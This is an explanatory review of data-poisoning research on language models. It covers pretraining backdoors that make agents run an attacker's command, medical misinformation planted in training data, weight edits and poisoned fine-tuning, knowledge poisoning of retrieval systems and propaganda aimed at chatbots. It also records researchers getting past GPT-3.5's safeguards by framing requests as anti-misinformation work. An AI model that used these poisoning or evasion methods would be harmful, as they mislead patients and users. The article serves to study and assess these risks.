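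Post-training seems to work best against behaviours that it directly discourages, such as harmful answers, and less well against behaviours that its examples don't cover. There are exceptions in both directions. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored Llama model on about 100,000 further harmless examples unrelated to the backdoor, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. Zhang and colleagues, however, contrast their failed attack with 2024 work by Hubinger and colleagues, in which safety training did not remove backdoors planted by fine-tuning.

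### A backdoor that makes an agent run commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (October 2026) tested a backdoor through the whole of training. The backdoor was meant to make an AI agent run a program of the attacker's choosing. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens, and poisoned only this stage. Clean post-training then turned the models into agents that issue commands on a user's computer. It used sample answers, preference pairs, and reinforcement learning with rewards for correct results on command-line tasks.

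The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, such as on a web page. The other was an ordinary-looking file path containing a particular company's name. A user's own request could include such a path, so the attacker would not need to do anything once the agent was in use.

The poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing and stated as fact that the trigger calls for the command. The researchers also tried fake conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command, which worked much less well. With the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate on the 4-billion-parameter agent was 3.2% using the conversations, compared with 92.7% using the documents. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training easily overwrites a learned response but doesn't correct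 a false belief.

The 92.7% figure counts a prompt as a success if the agent issues the command in any of 32 attempts. These are the results for the factual statements at 0.1% poison, after all post-training and averaged over three runs:

| Parameters | File path, any of 32 attempts | File path, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
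| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues prefer the 32-attempt measure because an agent in use may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. That measure is reasonable for judging the attacker's overall prospects, but the single-attempt rate better describes the risk per user request. The two rates together also show that the successes were concentrated in a minority of prompts. If every prompt with the rare string had a 1.8% chance of success at each attempt, about 44% of prompts (1 − 0.982³²) would succeed at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did.

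Post-training did not remove the backdoor and made it easier to see. With the file-path trigger, the backdoor's success rate in the 4-billion-parameter model over 32 attempts rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after training on sample answers. The model had not learned the agent's request format before that stage. Later preference training and reinforcement learning barely changed the rate.

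Tests on clean inputs did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. They performed about as well as an unpoisoned model on command-line tasks after post-training, and never issued the attacker's command on the ordinary test prompts.

Both triggers worked more often in larger models. All three sizes trained on the same amount of text with the same amount of poison, so the increase cannot be due to the number or share of poisoned documents. But individual runs varied widely. With the file-path trigger, success rates for the 1.7-billion-parameter agents ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% over 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to test any. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) also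 found that larger models generally learned harmful behaviour faster from poisoned fine-tuning data, although Google's Gemma-2 family probably showed the opposite trend.

### Comparing the two studies in documents and tokens

A poisoned share of 0.1% sounds small, but in a corpus of 100 billion tokens it amounts to 100 million tokens, almost 240 times the 420,000 in the 250-document experiment. Hu and colleagues therefore also tried much smaller amounts:

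| Backdoor | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, 600 million to 13 billion parameters | 250 | about 420,000 | At every size, before post-training |
| Agent, 4 billion parameters, file path | about 500,000 | 100 million | 92.7% over 32 attempts, 50.9% in one |
| Agent, 4 billion parameters, rare string | about 500,000 | 100 million | 10.5% over 32 attempts, 1.8% in one |
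| Agent, 4 billion parameters, rare string | 2,500 | about 500,000 | 1.4% over 32 attempts, 0.07% in one |
| Agent, five runs with various sizes and triggers | 250 | about 40,000 to 50,000 | 0% |

The run with 2,500 documents, a share of 0.0005%, comes closest to the gibberish experiment in number of tokens. The agent issued the command in about 7 of every 10,000 attempts. It never did so on the same tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor had some effect, but it was far from reliable. A share 20 times as large, 0.01%, gave an even lower result, 0.8% over 32 attempts, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance because they ran each setting only once.

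The agent study's runs with exactly 250 poisoned documents used the same number as the earlier gibberish study, but the documents were shorter. They averaged about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 in the gibberish study, so these runs contained roughly a ninth of the poisoned text. No run in the agent study matches the gibberish study in both the number of poisoned documents and the total number of poisoned tokens. The studies also differ in the behaviour they planted, their use of post-training and their test for success, and exceeding a threshold for gibberish is much easier than producing one specific command.

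A direct test of whether a backdoor takes a constant number of poisoned documents would hold that number fixed while the corpus grows. Hu and colleagues did three such runs with the rare string, each with 50,000 poisoned documents. Success over 32 attempts was 0.6% for the smallest model on 15 billion tokens, 20.8% for the middle one on 40 billion, and 0.8% for the largest on 100 billion. These figures do not show a constant effect, but they do not rule one out either, because success can vary widely between runs. Even at 0.1% poison, three otherwise identical runs of the largest model ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

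The agent results therefore don't contradict the 2025 finding about the gibberish backdoor. They show that an amount of text sufficient for that backdoor can be far too little to plant a harmful action that survives post-training. A harmful action might also need a roughly constant number of documents, but a much larger one. Settling this would require repeated runs with several numbers of poisoned documents and several corpus sizes, as in the 2025 experiment.

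### The claim that 250 documents can corrupt any model

Some of the overstatement in popular accounts began with the researchers themselves. In a short summary of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, co-authors Xander Davies and Yarin Gal wrote that 250 documents can plant a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume". The Independent quoted two other co-authors, Vasilios Mavroudis and Chris Hicks, who gave the same number without an upper limit on model size and added that an attacker could easily create 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles.

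Anthropic was more careful, limiting the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects and noting that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. In the experiment, 250 fairly long documents were enough to make models of up to 13 billion parameters that had not yet been post-trained produce gibberish after a trigger. This does not show that 250 documents can make any model give dangerous advice, leak data or run an attacker's program, and that number had no effect in the five agent runs that used it.

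Writing 250 articles is also much easier than getting them into a training corpus, as the odds for Wikipedia edits show. For this reason, Anthropic considers the finding less useful to attackers than it may seem. It points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of a single web page could always make that page longer.

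## Medical misinformation in a language model's training data

A language model can repeat false medical claims from its training data in response to an ordinary question about the subject, whereas a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues tested how much of this material it takes to make a model's medical answers more harmful. They also examined where an attacker could place such claims and how software might catch the resulting errors.

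### Medical text in The Pile

The Pile is a public training corpus of 22 smaller collections, including research papers and film subtitles. Alber and colleagues chose 60 medical concepts, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and searched the corpus for them. According to the technology news site TechSpot, they found more than 14 million references, in about 4.5% of all documents. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common, and the names of specific drugs were among the rarest.

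The researchers then examined which collections an outsider could plant text in if they were rebuilt today. They called a collection stable if people check what goes into it, for example through peer review or government vetting. Fifteen collections were stable, including research abstracts from PubMed, the US index of medical literature. The seven vulnerable collections were two web crawls, GitHub, Hacker News, Stack Exchange and two sets of user-submitted subtitles. Most medical references came from PubMed, but 27.4% came from unmoderated sources, according to Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*.

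That percentage depends on some debatable choices. Alber and colleagues counted Wikipedia as stable because volunteers police it, though they acknowledged that a well-timed edit could still get into a snapshot. The percentage also describes only where an attacker could try to place text, not how much of that text would get past a developer's filters.

### Training on false articles

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to write articles that looked like medical research but contradicted accepted practice in ways that could harm patients. They got past the model's safeguards by saying that the articles would help prevent misinformation. For less than $100, they generated 5,000 articles on each of ten concepts, or 50,000 articles, with an average length of 600 tokens. The remaining concepts served as controls. Tangermann's news report, *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data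 Is Misinformation*, gives a total of 150,000 articles, which is consistent with 50,000 for each of the three fields.

In the first experiment, the team trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters on 31.4 billion tokens each. They trained one model on only the original text. For each of the other six, they replaced either 0.5% or 1% of all training tokens with false articles from one field. At 1%, the false articles took up 314 million tokens, but 50,000 articles contain only about 30 million, so each article must have appeared about ten times on average. An attacker on the open web would need many more articles, or copies that get past the developer's removal of duplicates.

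The poisoned models produced more harmful text about the attacked concepts. TechSpot reports that they also produced more of it about medical subjects the false articles did not cover. The articles all presented bad advice in the confident style of a research paper, and the models may have learned that pattern along with the individual claims.

The second experiment looked for the smallest effective amount. The team trained models with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens and planted only vaccine misinformation, in shares that went down to 0.001%. That share converts as follows:

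0.001% × 104.7 billion tokens = about 1.05 million tokens

1.05 million tokens / 600 tokens per article = about 1,700 articles

The researchers themselves give a round figure of 2,000 articles, which cost them $5 to generate.

In both experiments, the researchers put the false articles directly into the training data. They did not post anything online or test whether the articles would get past a developer's filters. Tangermann's report repeats their statement that attackers need only "host harmful information online", but the experiments did not test that step.

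### The 4.8% increase in harmful answers

To measure harm, Alber and colleagues gave the models short sentence openings about a medical concept, such as its treatment or risks, and had them continue the text. Reviewers read hundreds of passages from poisoned and clean models and judged whether each could harm a patient. About half of the ten openings used for vaccines concerned side effects, risks or other harms. Artsi and colleagues call the prompts adversarial, although they are ordinary phrases that a patient might type. The resulting rates of harmful passages describe responses to these openings, not to medical questions in general.

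With 0.001% of the training tokens replaced, harmful content increased by 4.8%. The researchers' wording leaves open whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points, and the two readings are far apart. TechSpot reports that slightly more than 7% of this model's answers contained incorrect information. Taking 7% as the poisoned model's rate, the clean model's rate would be:

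- about 2.2% if the increase is 4.8 percentage points
- about 6.7% if the increase is relative

The number of passages settles the matter. Alber and colleagues describe 0.001% as the lowest share at which they found a statistically significant increase. A standard test for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, each measured on n passages, is:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

The 4.8% must be a difference in percentage points, from 2.2% to 7%, so the rate of harmful answers roughly tripled. Detecting a rise that large at the usual 5% significance level (one-sided, z > 1.645) takes about 100 passages per model. Detecting a relative increase of 4.8%, from 6.7% to 7%, would take about 33,000, and the reviewers read only hundreds.

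At this level of poisoning, more than nine in ten answers to the vaccine prompts were still not harmful, so Tangermann's headline exaggerates in describing the whole model as compromised.

The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on five medical benchmarks, which consist mainly of questions from licensing and entrance exams. A developer relying on those scores would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

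The team also tried three common remedies on poisoned 4-billion-parameter models, and none significantly reduced the harm. First, they instructed the models to follow evidence-based medicine. Second, they placed a relevant PubMed abstract before each prompt. The search covered 23.5 million abstracts but returned only nine different ones. Third, they took a model whose training data was 0.1% poisoned and fine-tuned it on 16,407 medical questions and answers. Alber and colleagues caution that none of these models had learned to follow instructions or make good use of added text, so the first two remedies might work better on a finished assistant.

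### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Because the benchmarks missed the problem, the researchers built a program that checks a model's answers one by one. It compares them with a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the relations between them. Each entry is a triplet, such as a drug, the relation "may treat" and a disease. The graph they chose, BIOS, draws on PubMed. After removing synonyms, they had 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets. The program works in four steps:

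1. GPT-4 reads the answer and rewrites its medical claims as triplets.
2. A smaller language model converts the terms of each triplet into embeddings and finds the closest concepts and relation in the graph. This lets the program match "lung cancer" with "lung carcinoma". If the graph contains the exact term, the program uses that and ignores near matches.
3. The program looks up the resulting triplet. If the graph contains it, the claim passes. If not, the program flags the claim as potentially harmful.
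4. For a negative claim, the program reverses the result. "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" becomes a search for aspirin as a treatment. The graph has no such entry, so the negative claim passes.

The program caught 91.9% of harmful passages (its recall), and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (its precision). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 85.7%. Artsi and colleagues give the precision as 81.3%, but that figure does not produce the reported F1 score.

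Alber and colleagues also give an accuracy of 78.1%, the share of all passages that the program judged correctly. Together, the figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful, and that the results for every 1,000 passages were roughly these:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 657 | 161 |
| Not flagged | 58 | 124 |

The program therefore flagged 161 of 285 harmless passages, or 56%. Precision looks high mainly because most passages in the test were harmful. If only 7% of answers were harmful, as in the least poisoned model, the same error rates would produce about 64 correct alerts and 525 false ones per 1,000 answers. Only 11% of alerts would be correct, and a clinician might soon ignore them.

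Many of these false alarms probably come from gaps in the graph. The program cannot distinguish a false claim from a true one that is missing from the graph, so it would flag a correct statement about a new drug. The gaps were severe in another database the researchers tried, the Unified Medical Language System, which contains so few relations other than synonyms that no path leads from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it. The program's F1 score was 99.3% on triplets taken from BIOS itself, some of them scrambled to make false claims, but 80.5% on individual claims that GPT-4 had extracted from ordinary text.

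Missing knowledge has the opposite effect on negative claims. If the graph does not list one of a drug's side effects, a false claim that the drug does not cause it would pass. Outdated knowledge can also let errors through, because PubMed still contains papers that recommend treatments doctors have since abandoned.

### Poisoned fine-tuning and edited weights

An attacker who controls a later stage of a model's development can have a much larger effect. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarise 1,200 discharge notes from real intensive-care patients. For each note, GPT-4 also wrote a sound and a harmful answer to each of three tasks: advising on a Covid-19 vaccine, prescribing drugs and ordering tests. The harmful answers advised against the vaccine, prescribed ibuprofen with the blood thinner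 warfarin, or ordered unnecessary scans, and they included reasons, such as a supposed conflict between the vaccine and the patient's illness.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 1,000 of the notes and tested it on the other 200. The table shows how often four of the models made each recommendation after training on sound answers and after training on harmful ones:

| Model | Covid-19 vaccine | Dangerous drug pair | Ultrasound |
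|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99.5% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 77.1% | 19.9% → 77.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% → 20.4% | 0.5% → 60.2% | 49.5% → 97.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% → 12.9% | 5.5% → 94.5% | 36.3% → 100% |
| PMC-Llama 13B, a medical model | 88.6% → 2.5% | 1.5% → 74.1% | 23.9% → 84.6% |

These shifts are much larger than those in the vaccine experiment, but the share of poisoned data was also much larger. Harmful recommendations became more common as the poisoned share of the fine-tuning data grew, and for CT scans and X-rays they levelled off only at about 75%. A few bad records in a hospital's dataset would not have this effect, so the more plausible attacker is someone who fine-tunes a model and distributes it.

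On three medical benchmarks, the poisoned versions of GPT-4o scored close to the clean ones in most cases. The largest drop was 6.5 percentage points, for the drug task on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts. Yang and colleagues also found that the parameters added in fine-tuning tended to be larger in poisoned Llama models, but a hospital would need a clean version of the model to see the difference.

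Rewording the prompts helped more, cutting the attack success rate on the fine-tuned GPT-4o by about 43 percentage points on average. When the researchers included reworded prompts in the poisoned training data, the reduction shrank to about 10 points, and for Llama-3.3 70B it disappeared.

An attacker with direct access to the parameters, also called weights, does not need training data at all. In earlier work, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, changed individual facts by editing about 1.1% of a model's weights. The method treats one layer of the network as a memory. A list of numbers k represents the subject, such as insulin, and the layer's weight matrix W turns it into another list, Wk, which represents what the model associates with that subject. To replace that association with a false one, v,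 the attacker changes the matrix. In simplified form:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. For any input x, the edit changes the layer's output in proportion to kᵀx, which measures how much x overlaps with k. Inputs with no overlap produce the same output as before, which helps explain why the method can change one fact without changing most others.

Han and colleagues tested 1,025 false biomedical statements. After each edit, the false completion became much more probable and the correct one less probable, including when they reworded the prompt. The models' perplexity on ordinary text did not change. Compared with fine-tuning on the same statements, the edits were better at planting the false fact and at leaving unrelated answers intact. With 1,048 false statements based on US medical licensing questions, an edited Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters differed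 from the original in 36% of its answers.

Such an attacker could upload the edited model to a public repository where hospitals look for models to adapt. A hospital can protect itself from this by getting the model from its original developer and checking that nobody has altered the file, but that does not help if the developer trained the model on false articles from the web.

### Threat analyses of hospital systems

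Hospitals also create their own training data, and many employees can add to it. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026), Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues constructed eight attack scenarios from 41 earlier security studies. In one, an insider manipulates images so that a radiology system misses disease in a particular group of patients, and the errors look like existing inequalities in care. In another, a coordinated group visits doctors with scripted symptoms, and AI note-taking software enters the invented histories into health records, which hospitals later use to train other systems. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that this second attack would cost $50,000 to $200,000.

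The researchers estimate that hospitals would commonly need 6 to 12 months to notice an attack, and three to five years for organ allocation, where patients are few and outcomes take a long time to appear. Privacy laws could add to the delay by limiting comparisons of records across patients and hospitals. These figures are projections, and none of the eight scenarios describes a documented incident. The researchers rate their confidence in five of the scenarios as medium and in the other three, including the scripted visits, as low.

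Abtahi and colleagues also state that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a healthcare model regardless of its dataset's size. They generalise from security research, including the 250-document result, which concerned a simple backdoor. It does not follow that a few hundred false articles would change what a model tells patients about vaccines.

As a defence, they propose running several different models, or successive versions of the same one, and having clinicians review cases where the outputs differ, but they have not tested this. Comparing outputs might reveal that a hospital's own model was poisoned, but models from several developers could still all produce the same falsehood from their web training data.

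### Larger models and post-training

The main objection to the vaccine experiment is that its models were very different from the assistants people use. They had at most 4 billion parameters and only continued a given text. Post-training might have removed much of the harm, and a larger model might have been less susceptible to the misinformation.

Some later evidence supports the first part of the objection. In the brand-comparison experiment by Graf and colleagues, which included the vaccine makers Pfizer and Moderna, poisoning affected larger models about as strongly as smaller ones before post-training. Afterwards, models with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while those with 709 million or more kept less than 15%. But the largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues planted false beliefs in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and those beliefs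 did survive post-training, although the poisoned share of the training data was a hundred times the smallest share that had worked in the vaccine experiment.

Size alone does not seem to prevent a model from learning false facts. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight existing models, the largest with 48 billion parameters, on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Four of the eight had already been trained to follow instructions. After training on 1,000 statements for each false fact, the models preferred the wrong capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests.

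The effect on decisions was much smaller. Tian and Rizoiu had each model answer seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was among four named cities. A fixed rule then used the answers to pick one of eight cities. The poisoned models led to the planted wrong city only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true statements. Overall accuracy fell further, by 3.3 to 26.4 points, because contradictory answers could also lead to another wrong city.

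The 48-billion-parameter model's choices of the planted city rose from 2.6% to 6.4%, and its accuracy fell from 84.2% to 78.9%. If medical facts behave the same way, asking a model about a single fact would be a poor guide to how it will advise patients. Alber and colleagues' reviewers judged passages of text, so their results do not show how often the errors would change a treatment.

These larger models, like those that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned, were given the false statements in concentrated form after their original training, with no later training to correct them. Both studies show that large models can absorb false claims, but neither shows whether a few thousand articles containing such claims, scattered through web-scale pretraining data, would still affect a finished assistant.

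Alber and colleagues estimated that an attack on a larger model, Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, would take 40,000 articles costing less than $100 in total. They got this figure by applying the same 0.001% to the larger corpus. False claims about vaccines, unlike a rare trigger, compete with a large amount of accurate text on the same subject, so the far smaller numbers that worked in the backdoor experiments might not be enough.

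In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training models on mixtures of true and false versions of the same facts. When at least half of the material was false, more than 55% of the models' answers switched from correct to incorrect. An attacker may therefore need fewer false articles to target a rarely mentioned drug than a common vaccine, because the corpus contains less accurate text about the drug.

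## An invented disease and a propaganda network that chatbots repeated

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and published a few texts about it online. By April, chatbots were describing it as real. Because she had just invented the disease, there was no accurate literature about it to compete with the false claims.

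### Bixonimania

Osmanovic Thunström got the idea while teaching students how developers build language models. She told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she wanted an example she could trace from its first mention on the web to a chatbot's answer. Her team published two blog posts on Medium and two papers on a preprint server, which hosts studies before peer review. The disease supposedly caused sore, itchy eyes and discoloured eyelids in people who spent a lot of time in front of screens.

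Anyone who read the papers could see they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and his university and its city do not exist. One paper stated that its contents were made up. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise for the use of their laboratory.

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* gives some of the chatbots' answers from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as an intriguing and relatively rare condition, and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit the condition. Some questions named bixonimania, while others were only about blue light and discoloured eyelids.

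When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens and blue-light glasses.

The hoax also fooled people. According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, three researchers at a medical institute in India cited the preprints in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which retracted the paper after the hoax came to light. The journal *Nature* reported the story in April 2026, and the preprint server has removed both preprints. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. That is plausible, but she doesn't compare their answers from before and after the citation.

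### Learning in training and lookup at answer time

A false claim can reach a chatbot's answer through the model's training, as in the vaccine experiment by Alber and colleagues, or through web pages that the chatbot looks up. Osmanovic Thunström mentions both routes, starting with Common Crawl and adding that chatbots also take in information from the internet in real time. Lookup is the more likely route for the answers of April 2024, because developers usually need many months to collect text, train a model and release it, and the first texts about bixonimania were at most a few months old. There were also only four of these texts, while the gibberish experiment used 250 documents, although a rare fact and a backdoor may not need the same amount of text.

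The chatbots probably did not just guess from the name, because a model given only the name would be more likely to take a word ending in "mania" for a psychiatric disorder. Gemini's answer also mentioned blue light, which must have come from the planted texts or from the question itself.

Asking the same models with web search switched off would have shown whether the fake papers reached the answers through training data or through search. Answers from 2025 are harder to interpret, because newer models could have trained on the texts by then. The experiment shows that obviously fake papers can end up in medical answers, but not how they got there. It also gives no error rate, because the evidence is individual answers rather than a count over a fixed set of questions. Nobody can repeat the experiment on the live web, because a search now turns up a Wikipedia page and news stories about the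 hoax.

### False reports in medical image databases

A controlled experiment can run the same system on clean and on corrupted sources. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, did this with systems that interpret X-rays and tissue slides. Such a system has a database of earlier images, each paired with a text such as a radiologist's report, and uses it in three steps:

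1. A retriever, a model that compares items, converts the new image into an embedding.
2. It picks the database image whose embedding is most similar.
3. A multimodal model receives the new image, the question and the text paired with the database image, and writes an answer.

The researchers measured the similarity of two embeddings a and b by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction:

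similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The retriever in these systems compares only images and does not check whether a report is true. An attacker who can add entries to the database can therefore pair a false report with an image that gets it retrieved.

The attacker does not know which images doctors will submit. Medical images of one kind look much alike, however, so their embeddings form clusters. Yang and colleagues sorted a sample of database images into 40 clusters and took the average embedding near the centre of each one as a target, μ. They then chose a real image close to each target and changed it slightly:

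maximise the similarity of f(x + δ) and μ, with no entry of δ larger than ε in either direction

Here f(x) is the embedding of image x. The perturbation budget ε was 16/255, or 16 brightness levels. The attack worked about as well when the researchers had no access to the retriever's parameters and estimated the right direction by making small random changes and observing the similarity. The 40 altered images made up less than 1% of each database. In one example, altering the image raised the share of queries with the poisoned entry among their five best matches from 0.01% to 5%.

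Obvious errors in the reports tended to fail, because the models already contain a good deal of medical knowledge and may correct them. The researchers had GPT-5 write subtler errors that made a finding sound less serious, replaced a disease with one that looks similar on the image, or lengthened the wait before a follow-up scan.

Across five models, the attack reduced performance by 8.78% on average. The paper does not specify the unit, but it appears to be percentage points, since GPT-5's scores fell by an average of 8.9 points over eleven measures. For questions with fixed answers, the researchers adjusted the scores for guessing:

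score = (accuracy − accuracy by chance) / (1 − accuracy by chance)

These are GPT-5's adjusted scores on four of the tests. The poisoned figures are averages for two retrievers, and the last column covers only the cases in which the system retrieved a poisoned entry:

| Test | No retrieval | Clean database | Poisoned database | Poisoned entry retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, yes/no questions (IU-XRay) | 88.3% | 93.9% | 92.8% | 87.4% |
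| Chest X-rays, yes/no questions (MIMIC-CXR) | 61.3% | 73.2% | 65.1% | 50.0% |
| Tissue slides (CRC100k) | 45.4% | 92.0% | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| Tissue slides (MHIST) | 31.4% | 69.2% | 48.8% | 30.0% |

Guessing on a yes/no question is right half the time, so the drop on MIMIC-CXR corresponds to a fall in ordinary accuracy from 86.6% to 82.5%. On all four tests, GPT-5 still did better with the poisoned database than with none. But when it received a false report, it did worse than with no report. On one set of tissue slides, it did no better than guessing.

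Part of that last difference may arise because images that match a poisoned entry are harder to interpret anyway, and the table has no clean result for the same images. The main test also gave the model only the single best match, whereas a system that reads several reports might detect that one disagrees with the others. But the false text clearly mattered, because performance recovered when the researchers kept the altered images and restored the original reports. Simple filters for unusual images, unusual texts or mismatched pairs barely reduced how often the system retrieved poisoned entries.

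An earlier paper, *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tested the effect of planting reports that contradicted their images. On questions about chest X-rays, the medical model LLaVA-Med had an F1 score of 58.0% with a clean database, 47.1% under the heaviest combined attack, and 59.1% when only the images were false. Both experiments assume an attacker who can add entries to the database. A hospital that reviews every addition would be harder to attack than one that accepts automatic updates.

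### The Pravda network

Public chatbots search the open web, where anyone can add a page. The Pravda network consists of about 150 web domains that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. It started in April 2022, targets 49 countries in dozens of languages and published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

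Hardly anyone reads these sites. NewsGuard puts one English-language site at 955 visitors a month, compared with an estimated 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The network's 67 Telegram channels had an average of 43 followers. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, recalls in *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* that the sites were so awkward for people to use that automated collection seemed to be their main purpose. It calls this tactic LLM grooming, which means mass-producing false stories so that language models will repeat them.

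Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German public broadcaster NDR, reached a similar conclusion about the network's German edition. She found that it published more than 800,000 articles in three years and that 80% of its sources were Telegram channels, according to Centrum.cz's Czech news report *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. That is about 730 articles a day, but the average in June 2026 was only about 100, so the German edition seems to have slowed down considerably.

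The network's lack of readers does not prove that its articles are meant for crawlers. Automated sites are cheap to run, and a contractor may simply have produced many articles that nobody wanted. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

### Measurements from 5% to 71%

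NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims that the Pravda network had spread, and Alyukov and colleagues tested four in April 2025. In 2026, NDR checked how often chatbots cited the network. In July 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots on claims spread by Russia, China and Iran (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*).

The British think tank Demos studied a source outside the Pravda network, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it, and the EU and the US have sanctioned it. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes the Demos results. In October the non-profit Global Disinformation Index (GDI) published *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence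 LLMs* (2026), about claims that mainstream media had hardly covered.

| Test | Questions | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, published March 2025 | 15 claims, each in three styles | Repeated the claim, with or without a caution | 33.55% of 450 answers |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 yes/no questions | Confirmed the claim | 5% of 416 answers |
| NDR, 2026 | 30 queries | Cited the Pravda network | 2 of 30 |
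| Demos, July 2026 | 50 claims in three languages | Endorsed the claim or treated it as a legitimate view | 16.6% of answers |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 15 claims, each in two styles | Failed to debunk the claim clearly | About a quarter of answers |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeated the claim, even with a warning | 70% (Claude) and 71% (Mistral) of 128 answers each |

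The definitions account for much of the spread. GDI's figures include answers that repeated a Russian claim and then cast doubt on it. When asked whether Russia had taken a certain Ukrainian village, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. A reader would hardly be misled by that answer, yet it counts towards the 70%. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. Multiplying the rates gives the share of all answers that stated a claim as fact:

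- Claude: 0.70 × 0.28 = about 20%
- Mistral: 0.71 × 0.48 = about 34%

The Demos result changes in the same way, rising from 16.6% to 47.5% if it includes the 30.9% of answers that discussed the topic without revealing that their source was under sanctions. Those additional answers did not necessarily support a false claim. The remaining 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

Three of the tests also measured how often chatbots cited the Pravda network itself, and these results are much closer together. NewsGuard found links to the network's articles in 56 of 450 answers (12%), Alyukov and colleagues in 34 of 416 (8%), and NDR in 2 of 30 (7%). NDR's sample is too small to give a precise rate, but its result is consistent with the other two.

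NewsGuard's 33.55% corresponds to 151 answers that repeated a claim, so at least 95 of them contained no link to a Pravda article. Two of the ten chatbots did not show sources, so some of those 95 may still have relied on the network. Others may have been based on a different site, since Pravda copies its stories from elsewhere.

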